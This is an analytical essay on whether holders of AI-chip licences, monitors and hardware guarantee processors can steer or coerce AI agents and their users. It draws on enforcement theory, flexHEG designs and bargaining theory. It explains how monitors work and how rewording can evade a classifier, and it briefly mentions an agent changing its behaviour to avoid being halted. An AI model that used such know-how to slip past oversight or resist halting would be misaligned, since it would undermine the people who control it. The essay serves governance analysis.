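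In Mara's case, "the agent never sends a payment" is a safety property. If the agent reads a bill, opens the bank's website and sends the money, it breaks the rule at the third step, and a monitor can stop it after the second. "The agent eventually sends the authority a payment" is a liveness property. However long the agent goes without paying, it may still pay later, so there is never a point at which it has definitely broken the rule. If the monitor stops the agent anyway, the agent will never pay.

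Stopping a program more often than necessary never breaks a safety property. Schneider mentions the extreme case, a rule that permits no runs at all. The licence holder is close to this position because a usage counter cannot distinguish a payment from a prescription renewal, so the holder can prevent payments only by preventing everything. Several monitors watching the same program enforce all of their prohibitions at once, so five licence holders with a monitor each could forbid more than one could, but they still couldn't make the agent write a letter.

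Because the monitor must judge each run on its own, it also cannot enforce rules that depend on comparing runs. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether a secret influences a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and no single run can show that. An agent's values raise a similar difficulty. An agent biased towards settling complaints would advise settling in many different cases, including those where Mara ought to fight, and the monitor observes only the case that arises. It can block a particular letter, but it cannot enforce a rule such as "the agent gives Mara's interests less weight".

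All this concerns monitors that can only stop a program. Later researchers have studied stronger ones that can also insert or suppress individual actions.

### Deadlines and the clock

A deadline does not solve the authority's problem. "The agent pays by Friday" is a safety property, because a run that reaches Saturday without a payment has broken the rule for good. But Schneider saw that a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. It cannot enforce this one because the passing of time breaks the rule, and a monitor cannot prevent time from passing.

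*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into a general test. It divides a system's actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. It also requires that the monitor not interfere with any run that has followed the rule so far.

A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids any login for at least three units of time after a failure. It cannot prevent the failure, but it can detect it and then block logins until enough time has passed.

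The other rule demands a delivery within three units of time of each request. After a request and three ticks, the system has still kept the rule, so the monitor must let it run. The next tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent a tick. In general, a monitor can enforce a rule only if each violation comes at a step that the monitor could have blocked. (Some computer program must also be able to check the rule.)

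Much of what matters to Mara is outside the monitor's control in this sense. The authority might be able to see the date change, a letter arrive from the hospital or Mara phone her insurer, but it cannot prevent any of these by stopping her agent. With a good enough monitor it could enforce "no payments for a day after a failed login at the bank", but not "the agent withdraws the complaint by Friday", because if it halted the agent on Thursday, the complaint would stand unless Mara withdrew it herself.

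### Whether a slower agent chooses differently

Throttling a chip does not in itself change an agent's output, though it may look more useful than halting to a holder who wants influence, because a slowed agent still acts. The same weights and input produce essentially the same text, only later, so the difference is in what has happened in the meantime.

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such delays affect performance, using 180 tasks in six kinds of computer game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. They ran each task both with the game paused while the model decided and with the game running. GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster decision model called Jev in five of the six games when the games paused. When they kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Scores generally fell further when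 the games ran at one and a half times and twice the normal speed, which affects an agent much as slowing its chip would. On a chip slowed to 1%, each GPT-6.1-sol response would take more than half an hour.

Other work in games supports this. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), the same reasoning gets an agent safely through a moment of Frogger when the game waits for it, but runs out of time before producing any move when the game keeps running. In *ROAR* (2026), which used multiplayer shooting games, real-time limits lowered every model's average score, although two small models held steady or gained slightly in some competitive settings.

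These agents became less effective, which is different from being pushed towards a particular goal. A delay steers the outcome when someone has already decided what happens if no answer arrives. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a simulated conveyor on which a default action replaces any late decision, however good that decision is.

Mara faces many such defaults. An insurer may close a claim if she doesn't reply within two weeks, and a subscription may renew unless she cancels it. Throttling her agent would make it more likely that she gets the outcome these organisations chose for people who don't answer. The authority could also set its own default, such as closing any complaint whose author fails to answer a letter within ten days, and then slow or halt her agent until the deadline passed. This fits Schneider's result, because "the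 agent never answers" is a safety property. The authority would get the outcome it wanted without changing the agent's values, because it controls both the chip and the rule about silence.

Throttling could also affect an agent's choices indirectly. A provider with slow chips might cut the amount of reasoning its model does before answering, to keep replies prompt. More reasoning delays replies even at normal speed. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), the share of answers that arrived within 10 seconds fell from 99.8% when the model reasoned with low effort to 91.1% with high effort.

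*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether less reasoning changes what a model chooses. Its 285 short scenarios each describe a person or animal in little danger while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-reader falls in, and the model must say which it would deal with first. As the effort setting rose from low to high, the share of answers that put the person or animal first fell from 17.54% to 12.02% for GLM 5.3 Flash and from 16.93% to 9.04% for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did not show this pattern.

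Less reasoning can therefore change some choices, and for particular models it shifts them in a particular direction. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) suggests another direction. In games where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, models built to reason at length took advantage of the others' contributions far more often than conventional models did. But this compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model reasons less.

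In other studies, the effort setting has had little effect. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), raising it for Claude Opus 5 increased the share of answers that involved reasoning from 0% to 21.8% but left the model's forced choices as concentrated as before. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the setting mostly acted as an upper limit and changed the length of the reasoning only modestly.

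Any lean comes from the model and the task. A holder who had tested Mara's model carefully might know that it becomes slightly more generous, or slightly more protective of dogs, when it has less time to think. If the provider responded to throttling by cutting the model's reasoning, the holder could use throttling to increase or reduce that lean. The holder couldn't choose a different lean, such as one towards dropping complaints.

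### Forbidding everything except one act

A monitor cannot compel an act by forbidding all others, though that seems to come close. Schneider's paper gives an example from online commerce, a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller's system may do nothing except serve that customer. Schneider points out that the rule does not guarantee service, because the system can still stop altogether. Such a guarantee would be a liveness property.

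How much an agent's option to stop matters depends on the agent and its instructions. Suppose Mara asks her agent to book an appointment with any cardiologist, and a monitor blocks every clinic except one that the authority favours. Basin and colleagues describe a version of their monitor that answers each request with "permit" or "deny", and the program tries something else after a denial. An agent built to finish its tasks would try clinics until it reached the permitted one, giving the authority the booking it wanted, which in practice is very close to steering.

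Suppose Mara had told the agent to book with her usual doctor or else come back to her. The same refusals would gain the authority nothing, because the agent would stop and ask. They would also gain it nothing if she had never wanted an appointment. The monitor can steer the agent only if someone else has given the agent an errand and the agent would rather do the permitted act than nothing. These conditions give Mara little protection when the agent is persistent and her instructions are loose, but much more when she has said what she will not accept.

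The tactic also requires the monitor to recognise every way of doing each forbidden thing. Schneider warned that a program might have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that a rule against sending works only if it covers them all. A usage counter cannot recognise any of them. It cannot distinguish a clinic's booking page from a spreadsheet, so it cannot block all the clinics but one. Someone who holds only a licence key is therefore far from being able to steer Mara's agent, but gets closer as the hardware becomes able to read what the agent is doing.

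## The case that selective refusal amounts to steering

If the authority can only grant or refuse a daily licence for Mara's agent, refusing it stops her prescriptions along with her complaint. Halting is harder to distinguish from steering when the authority can refuse more selectively. If the hardware lets it refuse one model and allow another, or block one letter and let the next one out, the authority decides which options remain. An agent that keeps working within those options may end up doing what the authority wanted, although nobody has edited its weights or instructions.

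Some engineers who design such hardware accept part of this argument. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that can enforce rules about their own use, and concede that whoever sets the rules "can also very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices". How close that power comes to steering depends on how selectively and how often the holder can refuse, and on what the holder knows at the time.

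### A second processor beside the AI chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second computer, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys inside and, in some versions, permanently disables the AI chip. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

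*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends a layout called an interlock, in which data and instructions can enter the AI chip only through the guarantee processor. The processor can inspect or block them even if the chip's internal workings are not trusted. It can also encrypt results leaving the chip so that only chosen recipients can read them.

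Petrie's usage counter registers only that some computation has taken place. A guarantee processor could apply rules to particular computations:

- It could run models that an authority has signed as safe and refuse others.
- It could run a powerful model only with specified safeguards in place, and only on approved chips. The designers call this controlled deployment.
- It could demand a licence for computations above a certain size, or for one specific job. The designers' example is a large training run that one or more authorities must sign. In principle, a holder could demand a signature for every job an agent runs.

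Petrie and colleagues distinguish rules from licences. A rule would generally apply to everyone, so it is hard to use against one person. Licences are discretionary, and the issuer can refuse one to a particular device or owner because of something that happened away from the chip. A rule against agents writing to the complaints office would affect every user, whereas a refused licence could affect Mara alone.

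Rules also give the holder speed. In the design in *Resourced Authority* (2026), a slow online process decides whether to sign a licence and how large a computing budget it carries, and a fast local process enforces that budget each time the model runs. A guarantee processor would work similarly. The holder writes a rule once, and the processor can apply it thousands of times a day without contacting the holder.

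Nobody has built the full system. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), current hardware can protect a model's weights from theft, but most hardware does not yet support full governance by the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne estimated that if manufacturers built flexHEG into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding parts to existing machines might take two to four years if the integration went smoothly.

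### Choosing an agent's values by approving its model

An approved-model list can change an agent's values without anyone editing them. Suppose Mara can choose between the two models that Buchanan and Foster trained, one almost indifferent to financial risk and the other cautious. If the authority signs only the cautious model, her agent, which used to prefer the portfolio returning 6%, will now prefer the safer one returning 5%, even though the authority only left a model off the list.

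The new model has the old one's instructions, memory and tools. It greets Mara in the same way and keeps track of which hospital owes her which form, but it gives different advice about her savings. A defender of the distinction between halting and steering could reply that the authority has replaced her agent without steering it, but for Mara the effect is the same as if someone had retrained the old model.

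The supply of models limits the authority, since a list can only select from those that developers have made. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on three model families. An authority that wanted agents to favour dropping complaints might find that no available model did.

The authority could loosen this limit in two ways. It could approve only a model it had trained itself, which would be steering by any definition. Or it could make approval depend on a test. Petrie and colleagues describe how a flexHEG chip could run an evaluation and certify the score without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. They have in mind tests of dangerous capabilities and safety, but the same method could certify how often a model advises people to settle. Developers who wanted approval would then have a reason to train their models towards a high score,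 and unlike the authority, they can edit the weights.

Required safeguards raise the same problem. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons leaves nearly all of Mara's business unaffected, but one that added a paragraph on the benefits of settling to every legal answer would steer her agent directly. A holder could make either piece of software a condition of running the model, so the power to require safeguards could be narrow or broad, depending on which ones the holder requires.

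Controlled deployment can also protect users. A developer could let another country run its model privately on sealed chips, under an arrangement that prevents the country from removing safeguards and the developer from revoking access. If Mara's agent ran this way, the developer could not read her medical correspondence or withdraw the model during a dispute.

Throttling can influence the choice of model too. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that when hardware slows down, an AI system must either take longer or keep its speed by switching to a weaker model. If the holder's throttling leads a provider to switch, customers get a model with different tendencies, though the provider chooses which one.

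Ma and colleagues also show that throttling can be selective. In simulations of Nvidia's A100 chip, they restricted the L2 cache, which stores recently used data. Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut the speed at which a model writes its reply by 80%, with almost no effect on how fast it reads the input. Reducing the cache's capacity to an eighth cut reading speed by up to 80% and barely affected writing. A holder with such controls could slow one stage of an agent's work without slowing another, but could not slow complaints without also slowing shopping lists, because both pass through the same stages.

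### Refusing until the right draft appears

Refusing individual outputs would give the holder much finer control than refusing models. Suppose the authority writes to Mara about her complaint and she tells the agent to deal with it. The agent drafts a reply that presses the complaint 70% of the time, asks for more time 25% of the time and withdraws the complaint 5% of the time. The guarantee processor blocks the first two kinds of reply, and the agent drafts again after each refusal.

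Each attempt has a 5% chance of producing C, so C takes 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 attempts on average. The chance that C has appeared passes 50% at the 14th attempt, is 64% after 20, and reaches 95% at the 59th. If a draft takes 30 seconds, 20 attempts take ten minutes. Once C appears, the agent sends it, withdrawing a complaint that it would have withdrawn only one time in 20 without the refusals.

The same calculation works for any pattern of refusal. If the agent produces draft *i* with probability *pᵢ* and the holder approves it with probability *aᵢ*, the share of draft *i* among the letters that get out is

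*pᵢaᵢ* ÷ (*p*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*a*₂ + *p*₃*a*₃)

and the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the sum in brackets.

| The holder's policy | A | B | C | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1 |
| Approve only C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Always approve C; approve A and B one time in ten | 48% | 17% | 34% | 6.9 |
| Approve half of all drafts without reading them | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2 |

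The third policy makes withdrawals about seven times as common as before, but it would be hard to detect from the letters alone because every kind of letter still gets out. The fourth changes only the delay, because the holder approves every draft with the same probability and that probability cancels out of the formula. Refusal shifts an agent's conduct only when the holder can tell the drafts apart.

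Refusal also cannot produce a draft that the agent would never write. If C has probability zero, the processor refuses every draft and Mara's letter is never sent. Language models seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has much the same effect. If each draft takes 30 seconds and has a one-in-a-billion chance of being C, the agent would take about 950 years on average to write it.

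A holder who signs or refuses one licence each morning, before the agent has written anything, is effectively following the fourth policy. On the days when the agent runs, it still presses the complaint 70% of the time. If the holder could instead read one draft a day and approve or reject it, getting C would still take 20 attempts on average, but that would mean 20 days. The chance of getting C within a two-week deadline would be about 51%, and if each refusal also stopped the chip, Mara's bills and prescriptions would wait too. A processor that checked a draft every 30 seconds could check more than 40,000 in the same two weeks.

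The calculation assumes that the drafts are independent, so that we learn nothing about the next attempt from a refusal. Real drafts may be linked, because some systems always pick the most probable next word, and then the same request tends to produce the same letter however often the processor refuses it. The 5% could also be an average of different cases. For example, Mara's agent might find her note saying "never withdraw" half the time. If it has a 10% chance of writing C when it overlooks the note and no chance when it finds it, the average is 5%. But once the agent has found the note and keeps it in view, no number of refusals will produce C.

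The calculation also assumes that the agent does not adapt. An agent that reads the refusals might work out what gets through and write C on the third attempt, or it might stop and tell Mara that something is blocking her letters. An agent might also change its behavior in advance to avoid being halted, which would give the holder influence without refusing anything.

### What the processor would have to recognise

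This depends on the processor identifying C drafts correctly, and small errors matter when C is rare. If the processor wrongly passes 2% of the A and B drafts, only 72% of the letters sent are withdrawals. If the agent writes C once in 200 drafts, the same error rate lowers the share to 20%.

Repeated attempts can also work against the holder. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone who doesn't mind being caught could keep modifying a forbidden computation until the check classifies it as permitted. If the check misses 5% of complaint letters and the agent rewords its letter after each refusal, the complaint gets out after 20 attempts on average. The authority and Mara would then both be relying on repeated attempts to get an unlikely result, and the outcome would depend on which result was more likely.

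Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee processor can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only if the computations differ. Their example is a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same whether the searcher means to repair them or exploit them. They also say a chip cannot verify who really benefits from a workload. A letter withdrawing Mara's complaint might reflect a fair settlement or the authority's pressure, and the processor would handle the same words either way.

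Verifying a model's goals is difficult for a different reason, which is that models may not have precisely defined goals, as Petrie and colleagues note. They think it may be possible to verify that developers trained a model to follow a particular written constitution, but doing this in practice, especially without exposing the developer's secrets, remains an open problem. Even a successful check would show only what the training aimed for, and training can fail, as it did for two of Dhoot and colleagues' four models.

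These limits constrain a holder who wants to enforce a rule such as "the agent must put the authority's interests first", but they do much less to stop one who wants a particular letter. A reader can tell a withdrawal from a complaint without a theory of the agent's goals.

The proposed guarantee processor would have little ability to interpret what a chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough power to double-check one of the 192 main processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. They estimate that a log of a chip's operations would come to about 10 kilobytes a second, but the log would record which calculations the chip performed on which blocks of memory, and wouldn't show whether the agent was settling or complaining. For harder judgements, they propose running a language model locally, either on the monitored chip or on separate secure hardware, to look for disguised workloads.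 A holder could use a similar model to read letters. A small one could probably sort withdrawals from complaints well enough, so the obstacle is mainly cost.

### Monitors that can edit

Schneider's theorem covers monitors that can only watch a program and stop it. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) worked out what a monitor gains if it can also edit the program's actions. Their edit automaton sits between a program and the outside world, and can suppress the program's actions before they take effect or insert its own. To accept an action, it inserts a copy and suppresses the original. To halt the program, it suppresses every action from then on. It can therefore do everything Schneider's monitor can, and more.

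The automaton's main technique is to accept the program's actions as if they had succeeded, hold them back from the outside world, and release them together once the whole sequence satisfies the rule. Databases do something similar with a bank transfer, where money must not leave one account unless it also arrives in the other.

One of their example rules is that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only stop programs cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it by withholding every action until the audit takes place, then releasing them all. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, so it has done nothing visible and has not broken the rule.

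If the authority required a payment instead of the audit, it would be demanding a ransom. The monitor would hold back Mara's letters, claims and renewals until her agent paid. The agent might never pay, but the authority would have moved from forbidding things to charging for them.

Ligatti and colleagues found an almost exact description of the rules that an edit automaton can enforce. The rule must accept a program that does nothing, and a computer must be able to check it on any finite run. On endless runs, the rule must be what they call a renewal property:

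An endless run obeys the rule if and only if infinitely many of its beginnings obey it.

Every safety property meets this condition, and so do some liveness properties, including the audit rule. The property "the program eventually closes every file it opens" does not meet it. A program could open file 2 before closing file 1, open file 3 before closing file 2, and so on forever. It would eventually close each file, but once it opened file 1, some file would always be open, so the automaton could never safely release what it was holding.

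Inserting actions is the more dangerous power for Mara, since a monitor that can insert a payment need not wait for her agent to make one. Ligatti and colleagues require a proper enforcer to leave alone any run that already obeys the rule, but an authority that wants to steer the agent has no reason to respect that requirement. Ligatti and colleagues also name several practical obstacles it would face. A monitor cannot insert a payment without the secret key the bank requires. It also cannot pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Time-sensitive actions are also hard to hold back.

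Under the flexHEG rules described above, the guarantee processor inspects, blocks and encrypts, but it inserts nothing. The harness is the layer of an agent that most resembles an edit automaton, because it can drop or add actions as it carries out the model's requests. Whoever controls the harness already has this power, and a holder who could dictate the safeguards in the harness might gain some of that power.

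### Supervisors that can only disable

Control engineers have studied the weaker power separately. In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory for systems that move from one distinct event to the next, such as a factory line whose machines start, finish and break down. A supervisor observes the events and, at each point, disables some of those that could happen next. It can never make an event happen, and it cannot disable events that are uncontrollable. For instance, it can keep a machine from starting, but it can't disable a breakdown. Basin and colleagues similarly distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

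The theory gives an exact test for whether a supervisor can hold a system to a set of permitted sequences. After any permitted beginning, every uncontrollable event that could happen next must lead to another permitted beginning. In symbols, let *K* be the set of permitted beginnings, Σᵤ the uncontrollable events and *L* everything the system can do. The condition is

*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

where *K*Σᵤ means a permitted beginning followed by one uncontrollable event.

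Suppose the authority wants to keep Mara's hospital records out of her complaint file. The supervisor can block her agent's request for the records, but it cannot stop the hospital from sending them once they are requested. A rule that forbids only the arrival of the records fails the test, because it permits the request, after which the supervisor cannot prevent the arrival. In the largest set of permitted sequences that passes, the agent never makes the request. The supervisor therefore blocks a harmless-looking step to prevent a later event that it could not block.

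This foresight makes refusal much more powerful, but it requires a model of everything the agent and its correspondents might do. Engineers can write such a model for a factory line, but an agent that reads mail and uses dozens of services has far more possible next steps. A supervisor that overlooked one route to the records would not protect them.

Ramadge and Wonham's theory can also require a supervisor to keep some desired end state always within reach. A holder could use this to leave the agent able to withdraw the complaint while disabling every alternative, one by one. The agent could still do nothing, because the theory guarantees only that the path stays open. Later extensions let a supervisor force some events, which is a different power from refusal.

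| What the holder has | What it can enforce | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for the whole chip | The agent does nothing | Favour one output over another |
| A list of approved models | The agent runs on one of the approved models | Give it a character that nobody has trained |
| Checks on each action | The agent never takes a step that the checks recognise and can block | Make the agent act |
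| An edit automaton | The same, plus rules such as "nothing gets out until the agent has paid" | Insert an action without the necessary keys, or withhold one that must take effect at once |

### How a power to halt could grow

The limits in the table hold only as long as the holder's equipment stays the same. FlexHEG chips would accept new rules through firmware updates, and Petrie and Aarne describe a way to make the updates compulsory:

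1. The guarantee processor runs firmware with a version number, and accepts a replacement only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it.
2. Each operating licence states the lowest version number it will accept.
3. If the processor's version is too low, or the chip has run too long without a new licence, the processor blocks the chip.

An owner can put off an update only until the current licence runs out, so with three-month licences the delay would be at most three months. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can bring licences and updates to it by any route.

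Suppose Mara's chip runs version 7, which checks only that her model is on the approved list. The authority then signs version 8, which also blocks letters to the complaints office, and from April it requires version 8 for every new licence. Mara must install it or lose her agent when her current licence runs out. In January the authority could only halt her agent, but by summer it has used the threat of halting to gain the power to refuse particular letters.

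An update can also change who has to approve later updates. David Dalrymple, who conceived the original flexHEG design, wanted the rules to restrict future rules, so that no later version could, for example, make a chip send information back to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, think this is most likely infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to apply them. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever change, so any mistake in it would be permanent. Even if they succeeded, the people who set the rules might not agree to bind themselves.

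Instead, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea is probably to build chips that only verify claims, perhaps with commitments that owners make voluntarily, and that cannot force updates. Such chips could prove to others what they had run, and their owners would still choose what to run.

A halting power could also be broader from the start than its published description. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider having rival blocs of countries build the security parts for each other's chips. They reject this for the guarantee processor because deliberate flaws in its licence mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. Hidden tampering could in principle go beyond refusal and alter a chip's results, which is one reason the designers want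 an open design that outsiders can inspect.

In the forced update, the authority needed two separate powers, signing licences and signing firmware. A body that holds both can write a rule and halt every chip that does not adopt it. If another body signs the firmware, the licence signer can only require a version that the firmware signer has already approved.

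## The case that a halting power is power over the person who depends on the agent

Suppose the authority cannot read Mara's letters, approve models or sign firmware, and can only renew or refuse the daily licence for her chip. By Schneider's theorem, it then cannot make her agent withdraw the complaint. But it can write to Mara, and she can withdraw the complaint herself.

Someone can make this argument while accepting that halting an agent does not change its values. The threat of a halt puts pressure on the person who depends on the agent, and she can do things that the authority could never make the agent do. Writers on trade, war and social life analysed such threats long before anyone proposed licensing chips.

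### Dependence as the source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade can give one country power over another, even though both benefit, because a sovereign state can always stop trading. The partner would then lose what it gains from the trade, so it has a reason to keep the other state content. That reason is stronger when the gains are large and when finding other buyers and suppliers would be slow and painful.

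Hirschman was thinking of Nazi Germany's dealings with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Breaking off trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria but little harm to Germany. Few people read the book at the time, but Eichengreen (2026), in *How dominant states shape trade patterns to advantage*, argues that it explains why globalisation may not survive today's conflicts between states.

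Hirschman's reasoning implies that the more Mara's agent does for her, the more she would lose without it. Every improvement in the agent therefore gives whoever can stop it more power over her.

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, put a similar idea in a form that covers any two people or groups. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

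power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends more on A the more B wants what A controls, and less the easier it is for B to get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson's example is a home builder who needs a loan. The lender has more power the more the builder wants the house, and less if other lenders will offer the money.

He allowed this power to extend beyond the thing B depends on. Someone who needs another person's love and respect may follow that person into crime. Similarly, an authority that controls only a chip licence can demand something unrelated to chips.

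Emerson also applied the equation in the other direction, so that B has power over A to the extent that A depends on B. A large customer has some power over a chip maker because the chip maker needs the sales. The authority needs nothing from Mara, so it has nearly all the power in their relationship.

People sometimes adjust to such a relationship by changing what they care about, so that giving in hurts less. Emerson calls this cost reduction. Mara might decide that her complaint was never very important, or that the authority had a point. This would ease her discomfort, but she would depend on the licence as much as before and be just as exposed to the next demand. A threat to halt the agent could therefore change Mara's values rather than the agent's.

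### Preventing an act and demanding one

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, distinguished two uses of threats in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A deterrent threat is meant to keep someone from acting. The threatener announces what will happen and then waits, perhaps forever. Schelling called using a threat to make someone act compellence, and he thought it was usually harder. It needs a deadline, since otherwise the other side can keep putting off the act. The threatener often has to start doing harm and continue until the other side gives way. The other side must also believe that the harm will stop once it complies.

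A licence can serve either purpose. The authority could tell Mara that her licence will lapse if she files a complaint, or that it will stay lapsed until she withdraws one. No monitor could force the agent to withdraw the complaint, but Mara can withdraw it herself to get her agent back.

The daily licence also removes some of the difficulties that Schelling saw in compellence. The authority doesn't have to act, because the chip stops by itself unless a new licence arrives. Once Mara gives in, the authority can restore her agent with a single signature, so its promise to stop the harm is easy to keep. It can also blame a late licence on a backlog, which would make it hard for her to prove she was threatened.

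Some designers of these mechanisms want a veto to work this way between states. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding operating licences. They don't expect the blocs to use this veto regularly, but they expect it to give countries that are behind in AI the leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. A licence circuit can't share technology, but a government might do so to keep its chips running. Unlike in Mara's case, the blocs could retaliate against one another.

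### What Mara would give up

A simple model shows how much the authority could demand. Let *q* be the chance that it carries out its threat if Mara refuses, *L* her daily loss without the agent, *S* the share of that loss that a substitute would recover, and *T* the number of days the agent would be off. If she weighs only the expected costs, she gives in when the demand costs her less than

*q* × *L* × (1 − *S*) × *T*

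Suppose losing the agent would cost Mara $200 a day in late fees, missed work and hours on the phone, and she thinks there is an even chance the authority will follow through.

| Mara's situation | *q* | *L* | *S* | *T* | The most she would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mediocre substitute, a month without the agent | 0.5 | $200 | 0.5 | 30 | $1,500 |
| A good substitute, a month without the agent | 0.5 | $200 | 0.9 | 30 | $300 |
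| A mediocre substitute, three days without the agent | 0.5 | $200 | 0.5 | 3 | $150 |

If she expects her complaint to win her $1,000, she drops it in the first case and pursues it in the other two, although the authority has the same switch in all three.

The ceiling applies to each demand separately. Giving in does not change any of the four quantities, so the authority can demand as much again the next month. Twelve monthly demands of $1,400 would cost Mara $16,800, whereas one month-long halt with a mediocre substitute would cost her $3,000. If she expects a series of demands, she may do better to refuse the first and accept the halt, provided that no further demands or halts follow.

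Schelling's point about assurance also affects how much Mara would give up. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the authority will cut her off even after she complies, complying lowers her risk only from 50% to 20%. In the first case, the most she would give up falls from $1,500 to $900. An authority with a reputation for breaking its word can therefore demand less.

The same inequality applies to a company that runs agents for many customers. Suppose the provider of Mara's agent has 10,000 chips that each earn $50 a day, and the authority asks it to close her account. Even if the provider expects only a 1% chance of a three-day halt if it refuses, and could recover half the loss by moving work elsewhere, its expected loss is 0.01 × $500,000 × 0.5 × 3 = $7,500. Her subscription is worth far less, so the provider has good reason to comply. Sharing chips with other customers makes Mara's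 agent hard to halt directly, but the provider can still close her account and would lose little by doing so.

### What the model leaves out

Mara's losses would probably vary from day to day. She might cope for a week, then miss a prescription and end up in hospital. People often give up more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of disaster, so the formula may understate what a sick user would concede. Some people accept a loss rather than yield to a threat, so it may overstate what a stubborn user would concede.

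The model also treats *q* as fixed, although the authority chooses whether to carry out its threats. A refusal might bring a lawsuit or bad publicity, and whether these risks have deterred real cut-offs is a historical question.

The model also leaves out Mara's efforts to escape. Hirschman criticised his own book on similar grounds in a 1978 essay, *Beyond Asymmetry*. He argued that a small country usually pays much more attention to the relationship than the large one does, and may work harder to reduce its dependence than the large one works to preserve it. Similarly, Mara thinks about her licence every morning, while the authority might have millions to deal with.

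The model starts with a demand, and its most serious omission is that Mara may comply before anyone makes one. Suppose she is deciding whether to file a complaint and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lead to a month without her agent. With a mediocre substitute, the expected loss is 0.1 × $200 × 0.5 × 30 = $300. If the complaint is worth only $250 to her, she doesn't file it, even though the authority has threatened nobody and may never have thought of refusing her licence. An investigator who searched the authority's files would find no evidence of pressure.

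In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that freedom means not being dominated. One person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning at their own discretion, without having to take the other's interests into account. They don't have to actually interfere. A slave with a kind master may live as he pleases, but only while the master allows it, so he has reason to flatter the master and watch what he says. On this view, Mara is unfree from the day her agent starts to need the licence, even if the authority renews it every day for 20 years.

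Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that the probability of interference is what matters, so a power that its owner will almost certainly never use takes away very little freedom. The model gives the same result, because the amount that Mara would give up approaches zero as *q* does.

Pettit's critics better explain what a threat can extract on a particular day. But Mara doesn't know *q* and has to guess it from the behaviour of officials she has never met, whom a new director could replace next month. A user in that position may be cautious even when the true risk is tiny, so a discretionary power can affect what she does long after its holder has decided never to use it.

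### Why reporting makes halting stronger

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, examines networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment instructions. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They found that a state may have one power without the other, because each also depends on the state's own laws and institutions. The United States could use SWIFT both ways, but it used the internet mainly to gather information.

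On AI chips, reporting would supply information about users, and halting would supply the chokepoint. The two are much more effective together, since someone who holds the halting power but knows nothing about the users can only make crude threats. The requests in Petrie's main licensing design are anonymous, but if Mara's chip also had to attest its identity, a sales record could link that identity to her name and address. The number of licences she used would suggest how heavily she relied on the agent, and a drop might mean she had found a substitute.

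Better information would also let the holder fit each demand to the person. Suppose half of all users would give up as much as $1,500 and the other half, who have good substitutes, only $300. A holder that cannot tell them apart has to demand the same from everyone. It would collect about $750 per user by asking for just under $1,500, since half would give in, but only about $300 per user by asking for just under $300, even though everyone would give in. A holder that knows who has good substitutes can ask each user for slightly less than their limit and collect about $900 on average.

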